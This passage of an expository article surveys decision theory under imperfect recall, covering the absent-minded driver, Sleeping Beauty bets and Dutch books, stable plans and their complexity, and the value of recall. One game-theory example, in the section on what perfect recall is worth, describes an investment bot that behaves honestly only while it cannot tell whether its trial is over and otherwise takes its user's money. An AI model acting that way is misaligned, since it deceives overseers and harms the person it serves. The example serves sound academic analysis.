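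On those nine trips he comes to an intersection fifteen times: three on the way to the disastrous area, four on the way home and eight on the way to the motel. If he wrote down the trip's eventual payoff at each intersection, the fifteen entries would add up to 24, or 8/5 per entry. A commenter on dadadarren's *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021) also points out that the higher figure is an average over decision points, not trips. The disastrous trips are shorter, so each contributes fewer entries. A driver with outcome-weighted beliefs would still value the trip at 4/3, because every destination keeps its original probability.

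The Forgetful Passenger refuses a $30 ticket at the start of the ride but accepts it at each intersection. He also changes his estimate because longer rides contain more visits. Aumann and colleagues use his ticket to argue for visit-weighted belief. If a ticket costs $33.33, a passenger who buys at every intersection breaks even on average, so they reason that this price should also look fair to him when he is at an intersection. It will look fair only if he gives the car a 1/3 chance of passing both intersections, which requires him to think he is at the first with probability 2/3.

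They add an example without absentmindedness, in which the passenger's probability for one destination starts at 1/3 and is certain to become 1/2 later. For instance, suppose the car is equally likely to take a route past a church, a route past a mill, or a route past both, and the passenger forgets each landmark once it is out of sight. At the church he can rule out only the route past the mill alone, so the route past both now has probability 1/2, and the same happens at the mill. He was certain to see at least one landmark, so he could have predicted the change. Both belief rules give 1/2 here, so a halfer can't object to visit-weighted belief simply because it makes opinions change predictably.

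### Bets against halfers

If one of the two beliefs led to clearly foolish bets, that would count against it. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet of this kind against outcome-weighted belief. In Beauty's terms, someone offers her a bet at every awakening that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. A halfer calculates

½ · 1.10 − ½ · 1 = 0.05

and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so over the whole experiment her average result is

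½ · 1.10 − ½ · 2 = −0.45

A thirder puts the value of each bet at ⅓ · 1.10 − ⅔ · 1 = −0.30 and refuses.

In this example, Beauty loses on average but still comes out ahead if the coin lands heads. Christopher Hitchcock's *Beauty and the bets* (2004) makes the loss certain with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer regards all of these bets as fair, and would want them if the terms were slightly better. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday bet and wins 10 at her one awakening, a net loss of 5. If it lands tails, she wins 15 on the Sunday bet and loses 10 at each of her two awakenings, which is also a net loss of 5.

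Kai Draper and Joel Pust offered halfers a reply in 2008, using an earlier observation by Frank Arntzenius. Beauty has the same information at every awakening, so if she accepts the bet now, she can expect to accept it at any other awakening. Under this plan-wide control, accepting means she loses 20 after tails and gains 10 after heads. With equal probabilities she loses 5 on average, so she refuses, and the Dutch book fails. Piccione and Rubinstein's bet fails for the same reason. Her estimate is 0.05 only under one-visit control, when she counts a single loss of $1 after tails. If she counts both losses, it is −0.45, which is the true expected value of the policy of accepting.

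There are Dutch books against thirders too, but the best-known one gives the bookmaker an unfair advantage. On Sunday he sells a thirder a bet on heads for 15, and on Monday he sells her a bet on tails for 20. Each bet pays 30 if it wins, so she pays 35 and gets back 30 however the coin lands. The scheme works only if he offers the tails bet on Monday alone, so he must know what day it is when Beauty does not. If she understood his scheme, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse. Hitchcock's bookmaker doesn't need to know the day, and could sell her the same bets even if he went to sleep and lost his memory along with her.

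Draper and Pust also describe a Dutch book against a halfer who raises her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. It works whatever she believes about her other choices. Suppose each bet pays 30. She would buy a bet on tails for 15 on Sunday and a bet on heads for 20 after learning that it is Monday, so she would spend 35 and get back 30 however the coin lands. Plan-wide control doesn't help her, because Monday happens only once and so she makes the second bet only once. A double-halfer would refuse the second bet, because her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

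### Matching the belief to the decision rule

The two kinds of control correspond to two decision theories. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. Accepting a bet today doesn't cause Beauty to accept one on another day, so under this theory she has one-visit control. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what she should expect on learning that she has done it. Accepting today is evidence that she accepts at every awakening with the same information, so under this theory she has plan-wide control, which covers past visits as well as future ones.

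Rachael Briggs (2010), in *Putting a value on Beauty*, showed that each theory fits one of the two beliefs. Conitzer sets out the proof. Let W be a possible course of events with original probability Cr(W), let N(W) be the number of awakenings in it, and let x(W) be what one bet gains or loses there. An evidential halfer keeps the probability Cr(W) and expects to make the bet N(W) times. She accepts if

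Σ Cr(W) · N(W) · x(W) > 0

A causal thirder counts only one bet, but her probability for W is already proportional to Cr(W) · N(W), so her condition for accepting is the same. Briggs proved that an agent who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, provided she has the same information at every awakening.

Each number of awakenings should enter the calculation once, either through the belief or through the consequences of the act. A causal halfer leaves it out, and an evidential thirder puts it in twice. The Forgetful Passenger's ticket makes the errors easy to see. These are the highest prices he would pay at an intersection:

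| Belief | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Visit-weighted | $33.33 | $40.00 |
| Outcome-weighted | $25.00 | $33.33 |

Buying at every intersection breaks even at a ticket price of $33.33. At $30, the causal passenger with outcome-weighted beliefs turns down this policy, which would earn him $5 per ride. At $35, the evidential passenger with visit-weighted beliefs buys every ticket he can and loses $2.50 per ride.

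The match also holds for decisions other than bets. Suppose an evidential agent with outcome-weighted beliefs is at information set X and considers different probabilities for its actions there. Changing these probabilities cannot affect R(X), the chance of reaching X at all, because the agent reaches X before it acts there. It also cannot affect courses of events that avoid X. The agent's expected payoff at X is therefore the expected payoff of the whole plan, minus a constant and divided by a constant, so the probabilities that look best at X also look best from the outset.

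For a causal agent with visit-weighted beliefs, Tewolde and colleagues prove that

∂U/∂b(a) = F(X) · E(a)

where U is the expected payoff of the plan before anything happens, b(a) is the probability of action a at X, and E(a) is what the agent expects from taking a on this visit only. The left side is the rate at which the plan improves as a becomes slightly more likely at every visit. If the plan is already the best one, moving probability from an action it uses to any other action cannot improve it, so the agent at X can't find a better action than the ones in the plan.

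In their 2022 working paper *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked whether choices based on self-locating ("de se") beliefs can agree with the best plan. They found, as Tewolde and colleagues report, that every ex ante optimal plan passes the evidential test with outcome-weighted beliefs, and that every plan that passes that test also passes the causal test with visit-weighted beliefs. Neither statement holds in reverse, so a plan can pass either test without being the best.

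### The four pairings on the road

The driver with payoffs 0, 4 and 1 can combine either belief with either theory. For each combination, the table gives the probability of continuing that he would have no reason to change on the road, and the expected payoff of using that probability, calculated at the bar.

| Belief | Decision theory | Probability of continuing | Value from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
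| Visit-weighted | Causal | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Outcome-weighted | Evidential | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Outcome-weighted | Causal | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Visit-weighted | Evidential | 0.53 | 1.28 |

To get 0.74, suppose that the driver expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection. With outcome-weighted beliefs he is at the second with probability q/2, so exiting is worth 4 · q/2 = 2q. Continuing is worth

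(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + q/2

These are equal when 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, which gives q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.743. If he had left the bar planning to continue with probability 2/3, he would value exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would prefer to continue. He underestimates how often he will be at the second intersection, where continuing means missing the turn home.

Even 0.74 may not be stable. Schwarz argues that a halfer who thinks about the first intersection should also change his opinion of the coin he is about to toss, just as Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. If the coin tells him to continue with probability p, then assuming he is at the first intersection, he should expect to continue with probability only p/(2 − p). With this correction, 0.74 is only the point where his preference switches from continuing for certain to exiting for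 certain. He never prefers tossing a coin to the better of these two options, so he has no plan that he would keep.

Milano and Perea get 0.53 by letting the driver's belief about where he is change with the probability he is considering. Evidential decision theory requires this, because his choice is also evidence of what he did at any earlier intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein get 4/9 by holding the belief fixed and giving the driver control over later visits but not past ones, which mixes the two theories. The mixture also undermines outcome-weighted belief. If the driver fixes his belief at 1 − q/2 and controls only later visits, he would keep a plan to continue with probability 1/2, which is worth 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein were therefore right that changing the belief does not by itself remove the paradox.

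Schwarz's 2008 draft concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory to absentminded agents should be a halfer. The table supports a weaker claim, since a thirder who follows causal decision theory also keeps to 2/3. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz (2015) finds that all four combinations lead to different solutions. Even the two that agree on 2/3 differ, because an evidential driver with outcome-weighted beliefs ranks the available coins exactly as he did in the bar and strictly prefers 2/3, while a causal driver with visit-weighted beliefs is indifferent among the coins.

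### Rooms that look different

Briggs's result assumes that Beauty always wakes with the same information. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book against a Beauty who follows evidential decision theory, whichever belief rule she uses.

In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and again forgets the earlier awakening. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and another decides whether Tuesday's is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. When Beauty wakes in a white room, three equally likely courses of events remain, each with exactly one white room. She also wakes in a black room in two of them and in a grey room in the third. Halfers and thirders agree on these probabilities.

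Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. She loses 2 overall either way. If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains 22 on the first bet and loses 24 on the one later bet. If it is not, she loses 20 on the first bet and gains 9 on each of the two later bets.

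A causal Beauty buys the first bet but refuses the later ones, because ⅔ · 33 = 22 is less than 24. An evidential Beauty in a white room notices that a black room would put her in exactly the same position with the colors swapped. If she accepts here, she can expect to accept there. She calculates

⅔ · 18 − ⅓ · 24 = 4

and accepts, although judged from Sunday the policy of accepting loses 3 on average. She has counted what she gains by accepting in black rooms but not what she loses there. The loss comes when black is paired with grey, and she has ruled that out because she is in a white room.

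Conitzer traces the problem to two errors that normally cancel. From a causal thirder's point of view, an evidential agent counts the effects of an act too many times, once for every situation like the present one. A halfer gives too little probability to courses of events that contain several situations she can't tell apart. The errors cancel exactly if the situations that are alike are also the ones she can't tell apart. White and black rooms are alike, but Beauty can tell them apart, so she makes the first error without the second to offset it.

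Beauty could escape by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choices in black rooms. Tewolde and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the evidential test, which changes the agent's behavior within one information set and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Conitzer finds this hard to justify. If we see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. A brain scan might show that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms, but it might just as well show that the room's color has no influence on her decisions, in which case the escape looks arbitrary.

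The bets work even without a forgetful agent. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, one for white rooms and one for black, who wake at the same time in separate rooms and bet from a joint account. If both follow evidential decision theory, they lose in the same way. He is less sure that this shows they are irrational, because two rational agents can reach an outcome that both consider worse than another. In the standard examples of this, though, the agents want different things, while the twins want the same thing.

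### Whether bets can settle what Beauty should believe

All of these arguments use a method that Conitzer examines in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* The method is to turn the puzzle into a decision problem, work out which choice each belief leads to, and ask whether that choice looks reasonable when we step back. But a belief leads to a choice only when combined with a decision rule, so a defender of either belief can blame the rule. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers this way. It accepts that a halfer who follows causal decision theory would lose to Hitchcock's bets, but argues that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem.

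Shaw, in *De se belief and rational choice*, goes further, arguing that the right choice in cases like Beauty's sometimes doesn't depend on the agent's self-locating beliefs at all. This would suit the policy-first approach, which finds the driver's best plan without using those beliefs. It would also mean that he couldn't use the plan to work out where he is.

Conitzer's colored rooms count against evidential decision theory, and so indirectly against halfers who rely on it to escape Hitchcock's bets. Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, raises an objection to halfers that involves no bets. It adds a second coin to the original experiment, which decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. The color has nothing to do with whether the original coin landed heads. But when Beauty sees red, three equally likely courses of events remain under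 outcome-weighted belief, and only one has heads, so her confidence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The same happens if she sees blue. Briggs counts this instability against the halfer position.

A halfer can keep the answer at 1/2, as John Pittard has argued she should. One way is to treat her present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings she actually has. If Monday's paper is red, she is then certain to see red after heads, but after tails she has only an even chance of seeing it on this awakening, and heads comes out at 1/2 again. But the same reasoning makes Monday twice as likely after heads as after tails, so she moves to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, which leaves her open to Draper and Pust's bets. A thirder answers 1/3 whether or not there is colored paper in the room, and 1/2 once she knows that it is Monday. But she has to accept that her confidence in heads will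 fall from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 when she wakes, although she knew on Sunday that she would wake.

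## Whether forgetful selves with the same goal find the best plan

With the right pairing of belief and decision theory, a forgetful agent that starts with the best plan has no reason to leave it. But some agents can also get stuck with an inferior plan, because they have no reason to leave that one either. This does not happen to the absent-minded driver, who under causal decision theory with visit-weighted beliefs would abandon any probability of continuing except 2/3.

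### Answering the same question twice

Suppose someone asks an agent the same question twice, and each time it must answer A or B. It cannot tell whether it has answered before. It gets 1 point for answering A both times, 2 points for answering B both times, and 0 if its answers differ. The best plan is to answer B both times.

Now suppose the agent has settled on A. Under one-visit control it takes its other answer as given, so it expects 1 from saying A and 0 from saying B. It says A both times and gets 1. This plan is stable, meaning that neither self can do better by changing only its own answer, even though both want the same thing.

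If the agent answers B with probability p, drawn afresh each time, its expected payoff is

U(p) = (1 − p)² + 2p²

There is another stable plan at p = 1/3. An agent that expects to say B a third of the time on the other occasion gets 2/3 on average whether it says A or B, so it has no reason to change. Yet this plan's payoff, U(1/3) = 2/3, is the lowest of any plan of this form. The best plan, the worst plan and "always A" all pass the one-visit test.

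Plan-wide control removes the problem here, because an agent that expects to give the same answer both times compares 1 with 2 and says B. In their 2024 paper on games with imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues note that plan-wide control always leads to the best plan when a lone agent has only one information set.

But if the questions are numbered, the agent knows which one it is answering, though it still forgets its first answer. It now has two information sets, and changing its choice at one no longer changes its choice at the other. "Always A" becomes stable under both kinds of control. Tewolde and colleagues use this numbered version, with left and right in place of A and B, and point out that the 2 could be any larger number. A stable plan can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Two teammates who cannot talk to each other have the same problem.

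### Why a good memory prevents this

Suppose the agent remembers its first answer. "Always A" now includes an instruction to say A even after saying B. A self that remembers saying B would ignore that instruction, because B yields 2 at that point and A yields nothing. The first self can foresee this, so it says B.

The same reasoning works for longer problems. The self making the final choice remembers what the agent has seen and done, so it can make the best choice for its situation. The self before it can count on that and choose accordingly, and so on back to the start. So if no self can improve the plan by changing its own part, no combination of changes can improve it either. Forgetting breaks this argument at the first step, because the best final choice depends on an earlier choice that the final self can't recall.

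The argument has to cover every self, including those that would never act under the plan. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) show what goes wrong otherwise. In a version of their example, an agent chooses left or right twice. The payoff is 1 for left then left, 0.01 for right then left, and 0 for anything that ends in right. If the agent forgets its first choice, it should finish with left whatever it did earlier, so it should start with left too. Left then left is therefore its only stable plan.

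If the agent remembers its first choice, a worse plan also becomes stable. Under this plan, the agent starts with right and then goes left, but would go right if it had started with left. The first self won't start with left, because right would follow and the agent would get nothing. The self that would make this mistake therefore never acts, so its mistake doesn't lower the plan's payoff as judged from the outset.

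Berker and colleagues call this a pathology, since an agent on its own could always ignore the extra information. They rule out the bad plan with a stricter test, published by Lambert, Marple and Shoham in 2019, in which the agent must consider its behavior at every information set it could have reached. With perfect recall, only the best plan passes. But the forgetful agent's "always A" does not rely on a mistake at some unvisited point. Even if the other answer is B one time in a hundred, saying A is still better, since it is worth 0.99 and saying B is worth 0.02.

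### Stable plans as points on a landscape

In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues worked out in general which plans are stable. They first write the agent's expected payoff as a sum over all the ways events could go, with each payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the choices and chance moves that lead to it. This sum is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the plan, like V(p) = 4p − 3p² for the driver. Conversely, for any polynomial in such probabilities, they can construct a forgetful agent with that expected payoff.

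They then prove that the plans stable under causal decision theory with visit-weighted belief are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of this polynomial. Each plan can be thought of as a location on a landscape, where the height of the ground is the plan's expected payoff. Fences surround the landscape because probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point is a location where the ground does not slope upward in any direction the fences leave open.

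For the agent asked twice, three values of p satisfy the first-order condition for a maximum. At p = 0, the expected payoff falls as p increases, so "always A" qualifies even though p = 1 gives a higher payoff. At p = 1, the payoff would keep rising if p could exceed 1. The third value, p = 1/3, is the minimum, where the slope is zero. The driver's expected payoff has a single peak, which is the only point that satisfies the condition in his case.

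The theorem depends on the earlier equation for this slope, ∂U/∂b(a) = F(X) · E(a). So if the agent visits the information set at all, there is no upward slope exactly when no self wants to change its action. If it never visits the set, the slope is zero and the condition holds automatically.

A test based on slopes can miss gains that need two changes at once. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses L, C or R, and may then have to choose X or Y. It may face the first choice twice, without knowing which time it is. It gets 5 for L, then R, then X, 1 for R the first time and then Y, and 0 for anything else. Suppose it plans to choose C, and to choose X if it reaches that choice. No single departure earns anything, so the plan is stable under one-visit control. But if the agent moved a small probability ε from C, half to L and half to R, its expected payoff would rise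 by 5 · (ε/2)².

An agent with plan-wide control would notice this gain, but it can get stuck on a different plan. If it plans R and then Y, it gets 1, and changing only one part of the plan lowers the payoff. The best plan is to toss a fair coin between L and R and then choose X, which is worth 5/4 but requires changing both parts at once.

### How hard the plans are to find

With perfect recall, a computer can find a single agent's best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to a huge family of problems that have no known efficient solution. Tewolde and colleagues show in the 2023 paper that the problem is NP-hard even when the agent has just one information set and no course of events has more than three moves. It is also NP-hard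 without absentmindedness. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is still NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a target or every plan misses it by a fixed margin such as 0.1.

A plan that is only stable under one-visit control is easier to find. The search belongs to CLS, a class of problems in which a solution always exists and small improvements lead to one, though possibly after an enormous number of steps. Finding such a plan to many decimal places is as hard as any problem in CLS, but an efficient method exists if modest accuracy is enough. The 2023 proof that the search belongs to CLS relies on a known lower limit on how often the agent visits an information set. The 2024 paper removes this condition by measuring every gain from the outset.

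Even checking whether a plan is stable is harder under plan-wide control. The agent has to consider every way of mixing its actions, which may mean maximizing a complicated polynomial, whereas under one-visit control it only has to compare its actions one at a time.

Finding a good stable plan is still hard. The best plan is itself stable, so some stable plan reaches a given payoff exactly when some plan does, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. An agent may therefore have no practical way to tell whether the stable plan it has found is good.

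### When other players are involved

The 2024 paper extends these results to games with several players, where forgetting can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game with perfect recall has at least one, but the forgetful penalty shooter's game has none. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the shooter should pick one side and stick to it, so that her two choices agree. But then the goalkeeper should dive to that side.

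Lambert, Marple and Shoham proved that an equilibrium always exists if each self controls only one visit. In one such equilibrium, the shooter tosses a fair coin at each choice and the goalkeeper dives each way half the time. The shooter then spoils half her shots, and neither of her selves can change that alone.

Earlier researchers proved that an equilibrium exists by turning the game into a larger one with perfect recall and applying a fixed-point theorem. The larger game can be enormous, so Tewolde and colleagues work with the original game instead. They define an adjustment in which every self moves probability toward actions that would do better than its present mix. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of plans unchanged, and under those plans no self wants to change.

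The table gives the difficulty of each problem when only a very small error is acceptable.

| Kind of plan | One agent | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, or Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, may not exist |
| Stable under plan-wide control | PLS-complete if the number of actions per information set is fixed | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, may not exist |
| Stable under one-visit control | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete, always exists |

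A "complete" problem is as hard as any other in its class. PPAD contains the search for Nash equilibria in ordinary games, and PLS covers searches by step-by-step improvement, including those in CLS. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP, meaning that its hardest problems would stay difficult even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. The entries for NP and Σ₂ᴾ concern yes-or-no questions, either whether a plan with a given payoff exists or whether an equilibrium exists. The other entries concern finding a plan.

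Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It does require less of them, but partly because it accepts more plans, including the shooter's two coin tosses and the worst plan for the agent who is asked twice.

### Searching for plans in practice

Results about the hardest cases don't establish how well an ordinary search will do. For the agent asked twice, the slope of U is 6p − 2, so a program that climbs uphill from any p below 1/3 will end at "always A". If the program picks its starting point at random, it ends there one time in three.

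Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmark problems of this kind and ran several algorithms on 61 of them. Some of the problems are random decision trees, and others model a tester examining an agent that cannot tell whether it is being tested. A third group resembles the game Battleship with a privacy rule. The agent searches for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and remembers the ones it finds, but it must forget every unsuitable candidate it has checked, so it may pick the same one again.

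One algorithm, Gurobi, is a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. It finished on only 28 percent of the problems, all of them small. The other algorithms search only for plans that are stable under one-visit control. Gradient descent improves the plan in small steps. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the agent's actual mix, then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals.

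A variant of regret matching that resets negative totals to zero reached a stable plan on 90 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for gradient descent. It matched the highest payoff any algorithm found on 70 percent of the problems, compared with 44 percent for gradient descent. AMSGrad, a more elaborate gradient method, reached a stable plan on 98 percent but matched the highest payoff on only 61 percent. The experimenters used the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad on each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

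In the main results, whenever Gurobi finished and so established the best possible payoff, the other algorithms reached it too. This is encouraging, but those problems were small. On three of the random problems, Gurobi ran out of time but still found a better plan than the other algorithms did. In one case it reached 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the next best algorithm. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both converge to a stable plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

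### What perfect recall is worth

Forgetting can lower the payoff of the best plan, or it can leave that payoff unchanged but make the plan hard for the selves to settle on. Berker and colleagues measure the first effect with a ratio they call the value of recall, the agent's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall here restores only what the agent once knew. A driver who remembered passing an exit would always get home, for a payoff of 4. The driver who forgets can average 4/3, so his value of recall is 3.

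For the agent asked twice, the ratio is 2/2 = 1. Its best plan loses nothing by forgetting, and its only trouble is coordination.

Berker and colleagues prove that for a single agent, forgetting can lower the payoff of the best plan only if the problem involves absentmindedness or chance. Without either, the agent can pick the best outcome in advance and assign an action to each information set on the path to it. No information set appears twice on that path, so the instructions never conflict, and the agent can follow them without remembering anything.

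With absentmindedness, the instructions may conflict, as they do for the driver, who has to continue once and exit once. To bound the loss, Berker and colleagues compute a coefficient for each outcome. For each information set that the path visits repeatedly, they find the share of visits on which each action occurs, then multiply these shares together, once for each time the action occurs. The way home has a coefficient of ½ · ½ = 1/4, which is the chance of getting home if the driver continues half the time. As long as none of the three destinations has a negative payoff, perfect recall can multiply his best payoff by at most 4.

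The loss can be much larger on longer paths. Suppose someone must choose left five times and then right five times, forgetting everything after each choice, and gets a payoff of 1 for the full sequence and 0 otherwise. Someone with perfect recall would always succeed, but the best plan without it is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1 in 1,024.

Chance can have a similar effect without absentmindedness. Suppose chance picks one of n equally likely actions, and an agent must copy it twice. The agent sees the action before the first copy but has forgotten it by the second. It would always succeed with perfect recall, but without it, it succeeds with probability 1/n.

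When other players are involved, a better memory can leave everyone worse off. In another of Berker and colleagues' examples, Alice decides whether to let an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it has a reason to be honest, because cheating would probably get it caught during the trial. Alice can then trust it, and both gain. If Bobble remembers the trial, it will behave until it has her money and then take it. Alice foresees this and declines, so both end up with less.

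### Repairing part of the driver's memory

If perfect recall is impractical, an agent might repair its memory in a few places. Choosing which places is NP-hard, according to Berker and colleagues, even for someone who can instantly look up the value of the best plan after any repair. They also find that a partial repair can introduce a worse stable plan. For example, the agent asked twice would have said B under plan-wide control, but once the questions are numbered and it can tell them apart, "always A" becomes stable.

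The driver shows how much a partial repair might be worth. As an invented illustration, suppose that on some nights he can see a mark at the second exit. It is visible with probability m and never appears at the first exit. When he sees it, he knows where he is and turns off for home. Otherwise he continues with probability p, so his expected payoff is

p · [4m + (1 − m)(4 − 3p)] = 4p − 3(1 − m)p²

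For m up to 1/3, his payoff is highest at p = 2/(3(1 − m)), where it equals 4/(3(1 − m)). For larger m, that formula would put p above 1, so he should always continue unless he sees the mark, which gives him 1 + 3m.

| Chance of seeing the mark at the second exit | Probability of continuing without a mark | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
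| 1/3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

At first, each percentage point of reliability adds a little over 0.013 to his payoff. The gain per point rises to 0.03 when m reaches 1/3 and stays there. It rises because he can rely on the mark more as it becomes more reliable. If he still continued with probability 2/3 when m was 1/3, he would average only 1.78. He gets 2 by no longer randomizing and relying on the mark to stop him.

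To benefit this much from the mark, he also has to recognize that an unmarked intersection is more likely to be the first. If he estimated his position as if there were no marks, then under one-visit control with m = 1/3 he would settle on continuing four times in five, and average 1.92.

This driver wastes some of the mark's value but is still better off with it. Board shows that additional information can make an agent worse off when information sets overlap instead of partitioning the decision points. Such overlap can occur when an agent fails to draw conclusions from what it does not notice.

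Suppose a driver is equally likely to be on a northern, a middle or a southern road. A detour gains him 3 on the middle road and loses him 2 on either of the others. If he knows nothing about where he is, the detour is worth −1/3 on average, so he declines it and gets 0.

Now suppose he recognizes the middle road when he is on it, and can rule out the southern road when he is on the northern one, and vice versa. On the northern road, he thinks he is equally likely to be there or on the middle road. The detour now looks worth ½ · 3 − ½ · 2 = ½, so he takes it. He makes the same mistake on the southern road and correctly takes the detour on the middle one, so he always takes it and loses 1/3 on average, which is worse than he did when he knew less. If he had realized that he would have recognized the middle road, he would have taken the detour only there, for an average gain of 1.

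### Drivers in the laboratory

This is difficult to test on people, because someone who makes two choices a few minutes apart will usually remember the first. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither make subjects absent-minded nor control for whether they are. They instead tested the two-agent model from Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, with pairs of people playing the driver, so no one had to forget anything.

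When the experimenters repeatedly rematched the subjects at random, the results strongly supported the model's equilibrium, which coincides with the driver's ex ante optimal plan. Rematching matters because two people who stay together could learn to divide the roles, with one always exiting and the other always continuing, which a real driver cannot do.

The experiment therefore supports Gilboa's model as an account of how two people with a shared payoff behave, but it is weaker evidence about a single forgetful person. Piccione and Rubinstein's objection to the model also applies to the experiment, because each subject knew that someone else might be making the other choice and had no reason to think that changing their own mind would change that choice too.

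In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (2006), Cary Deck and Sudipta Sarangi tried to make subjects actually forget. In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2014), Levati, Uhl and Zultan then compared what people planned in a modified version of the driver's problem with what they did when they had to act. They conclude that absent-minded people who cannot commit themselves in advance are prone to depart from their plans. This does not contradict Huck and Müller, who did not ask their subjects for a plan and so could not observe anyone abandoning one.

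## How a later self infers its willpower from remembered acts

The driver's selves all want him to get home and fail only because they lack information, whereas Bénabou and Tirole consider selves that want different things. A smoker might decide on Friday to give up over the weekend, knowing that by Saturday afternoon she will want a cigarette more than she wants to keep her resolution. She could ask a friend to lock her cigarettes away, and economists have written a good deal about such external commitments. Bénabou and Tirole ask how a resolution can hold when only the person who made it can enforce it.

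One of their examples is the New York cabdriver. Camerer and colleagues (1997) found evidence that many cabdrivers work until they have earned a fixed sum for the day, although Farber (2003) disputed this. Such a target might protect a cabdriver against the temptation to quit early. But on a slow evening he is alone and exhausted, and nothing stops him from going home before he reaches the target.

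The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation because they see each lapse as a precedent. A smoker who gives in today expects to give in tomorrow too, so more than one cigarette is at stake. Bénabou and Tirole adopt this idea but think Ainslie doesn't clearly explain why one lapse should make the next more likely. In their model, the smoker learns from a lapse what kind of person she is, and this makes another lapse more likely.

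### Two days and two temptations

The model covers two days, such as a weekend. Each morning the smoker decides whether to try to abstain. If she doesn't try, she smokes from the start and gets an immediate payoff of a. If she tries, a stronger craving comes in the afternoon, and she either holds out or gives in. Holding out causes her discomfort c and brings a later benefit B, such as better health. Giving in spares her the discomfort but brings a smaller later benefit, b. Bénabou and Tirole apply the same model to an academic who chooses between a safe project and an ambitious one, and may abandon the ambitious one when it becomes difficult.

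On Friday, the smoker takes these payoffs at face value, but she gives a temptation more weight when it is in front of her. In the morning she values smoking at a/γ, where γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.5, an immediate payoff of 2 attracts her as much as a later payoff of 4. In the afternoon, she counts the discomfort of holding out as c/β.

She knows γ when she makes her morning decision, but she learns β only by experiencing the craving. Her β is the same on both days, with a low value, w, if she is weak-willed and a high value, s, if she is strong-willed. Before Saturday she assigns probability r₁ to being strong-willed, and this is her initial self-reputation.

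If she gives in on Saturday, she remembers the lapse on Sunday with probability λ. Otherwise, she remembers Saturday as if she had held out. She never remembers a lapse that did not happen. Bénabou and Tirole assume this asymmetry because people tend to forget unflattering events more readily than flattering ones, but they do not consider it essential to their main results. In this version of the model, the smoker knows c for certain, so she can't blame a lapse on an unusually bad craving.

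### Why she has to forget the motive

On Sunday morning, the smoker no longer remembers how strong her will was on Saturday afternoon. Like the dieter, she learns about her willpower from her acts only because she has forgotten what she felt.

Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, point out that inferring willpower from past acts requires an unusual kind of ignorance. The trait must last, or Saturday's conduct would be no guide to Sunday's, yet the person must be unable to remember how strong it is. Someone who tries a new food learns her taste for it at the first bite and afterwards remembers whether she liked it. Willpower is different if people recall cravings less reliably than acts. In the model, the smoker forgets the craving completely, which exaggerates this difference.

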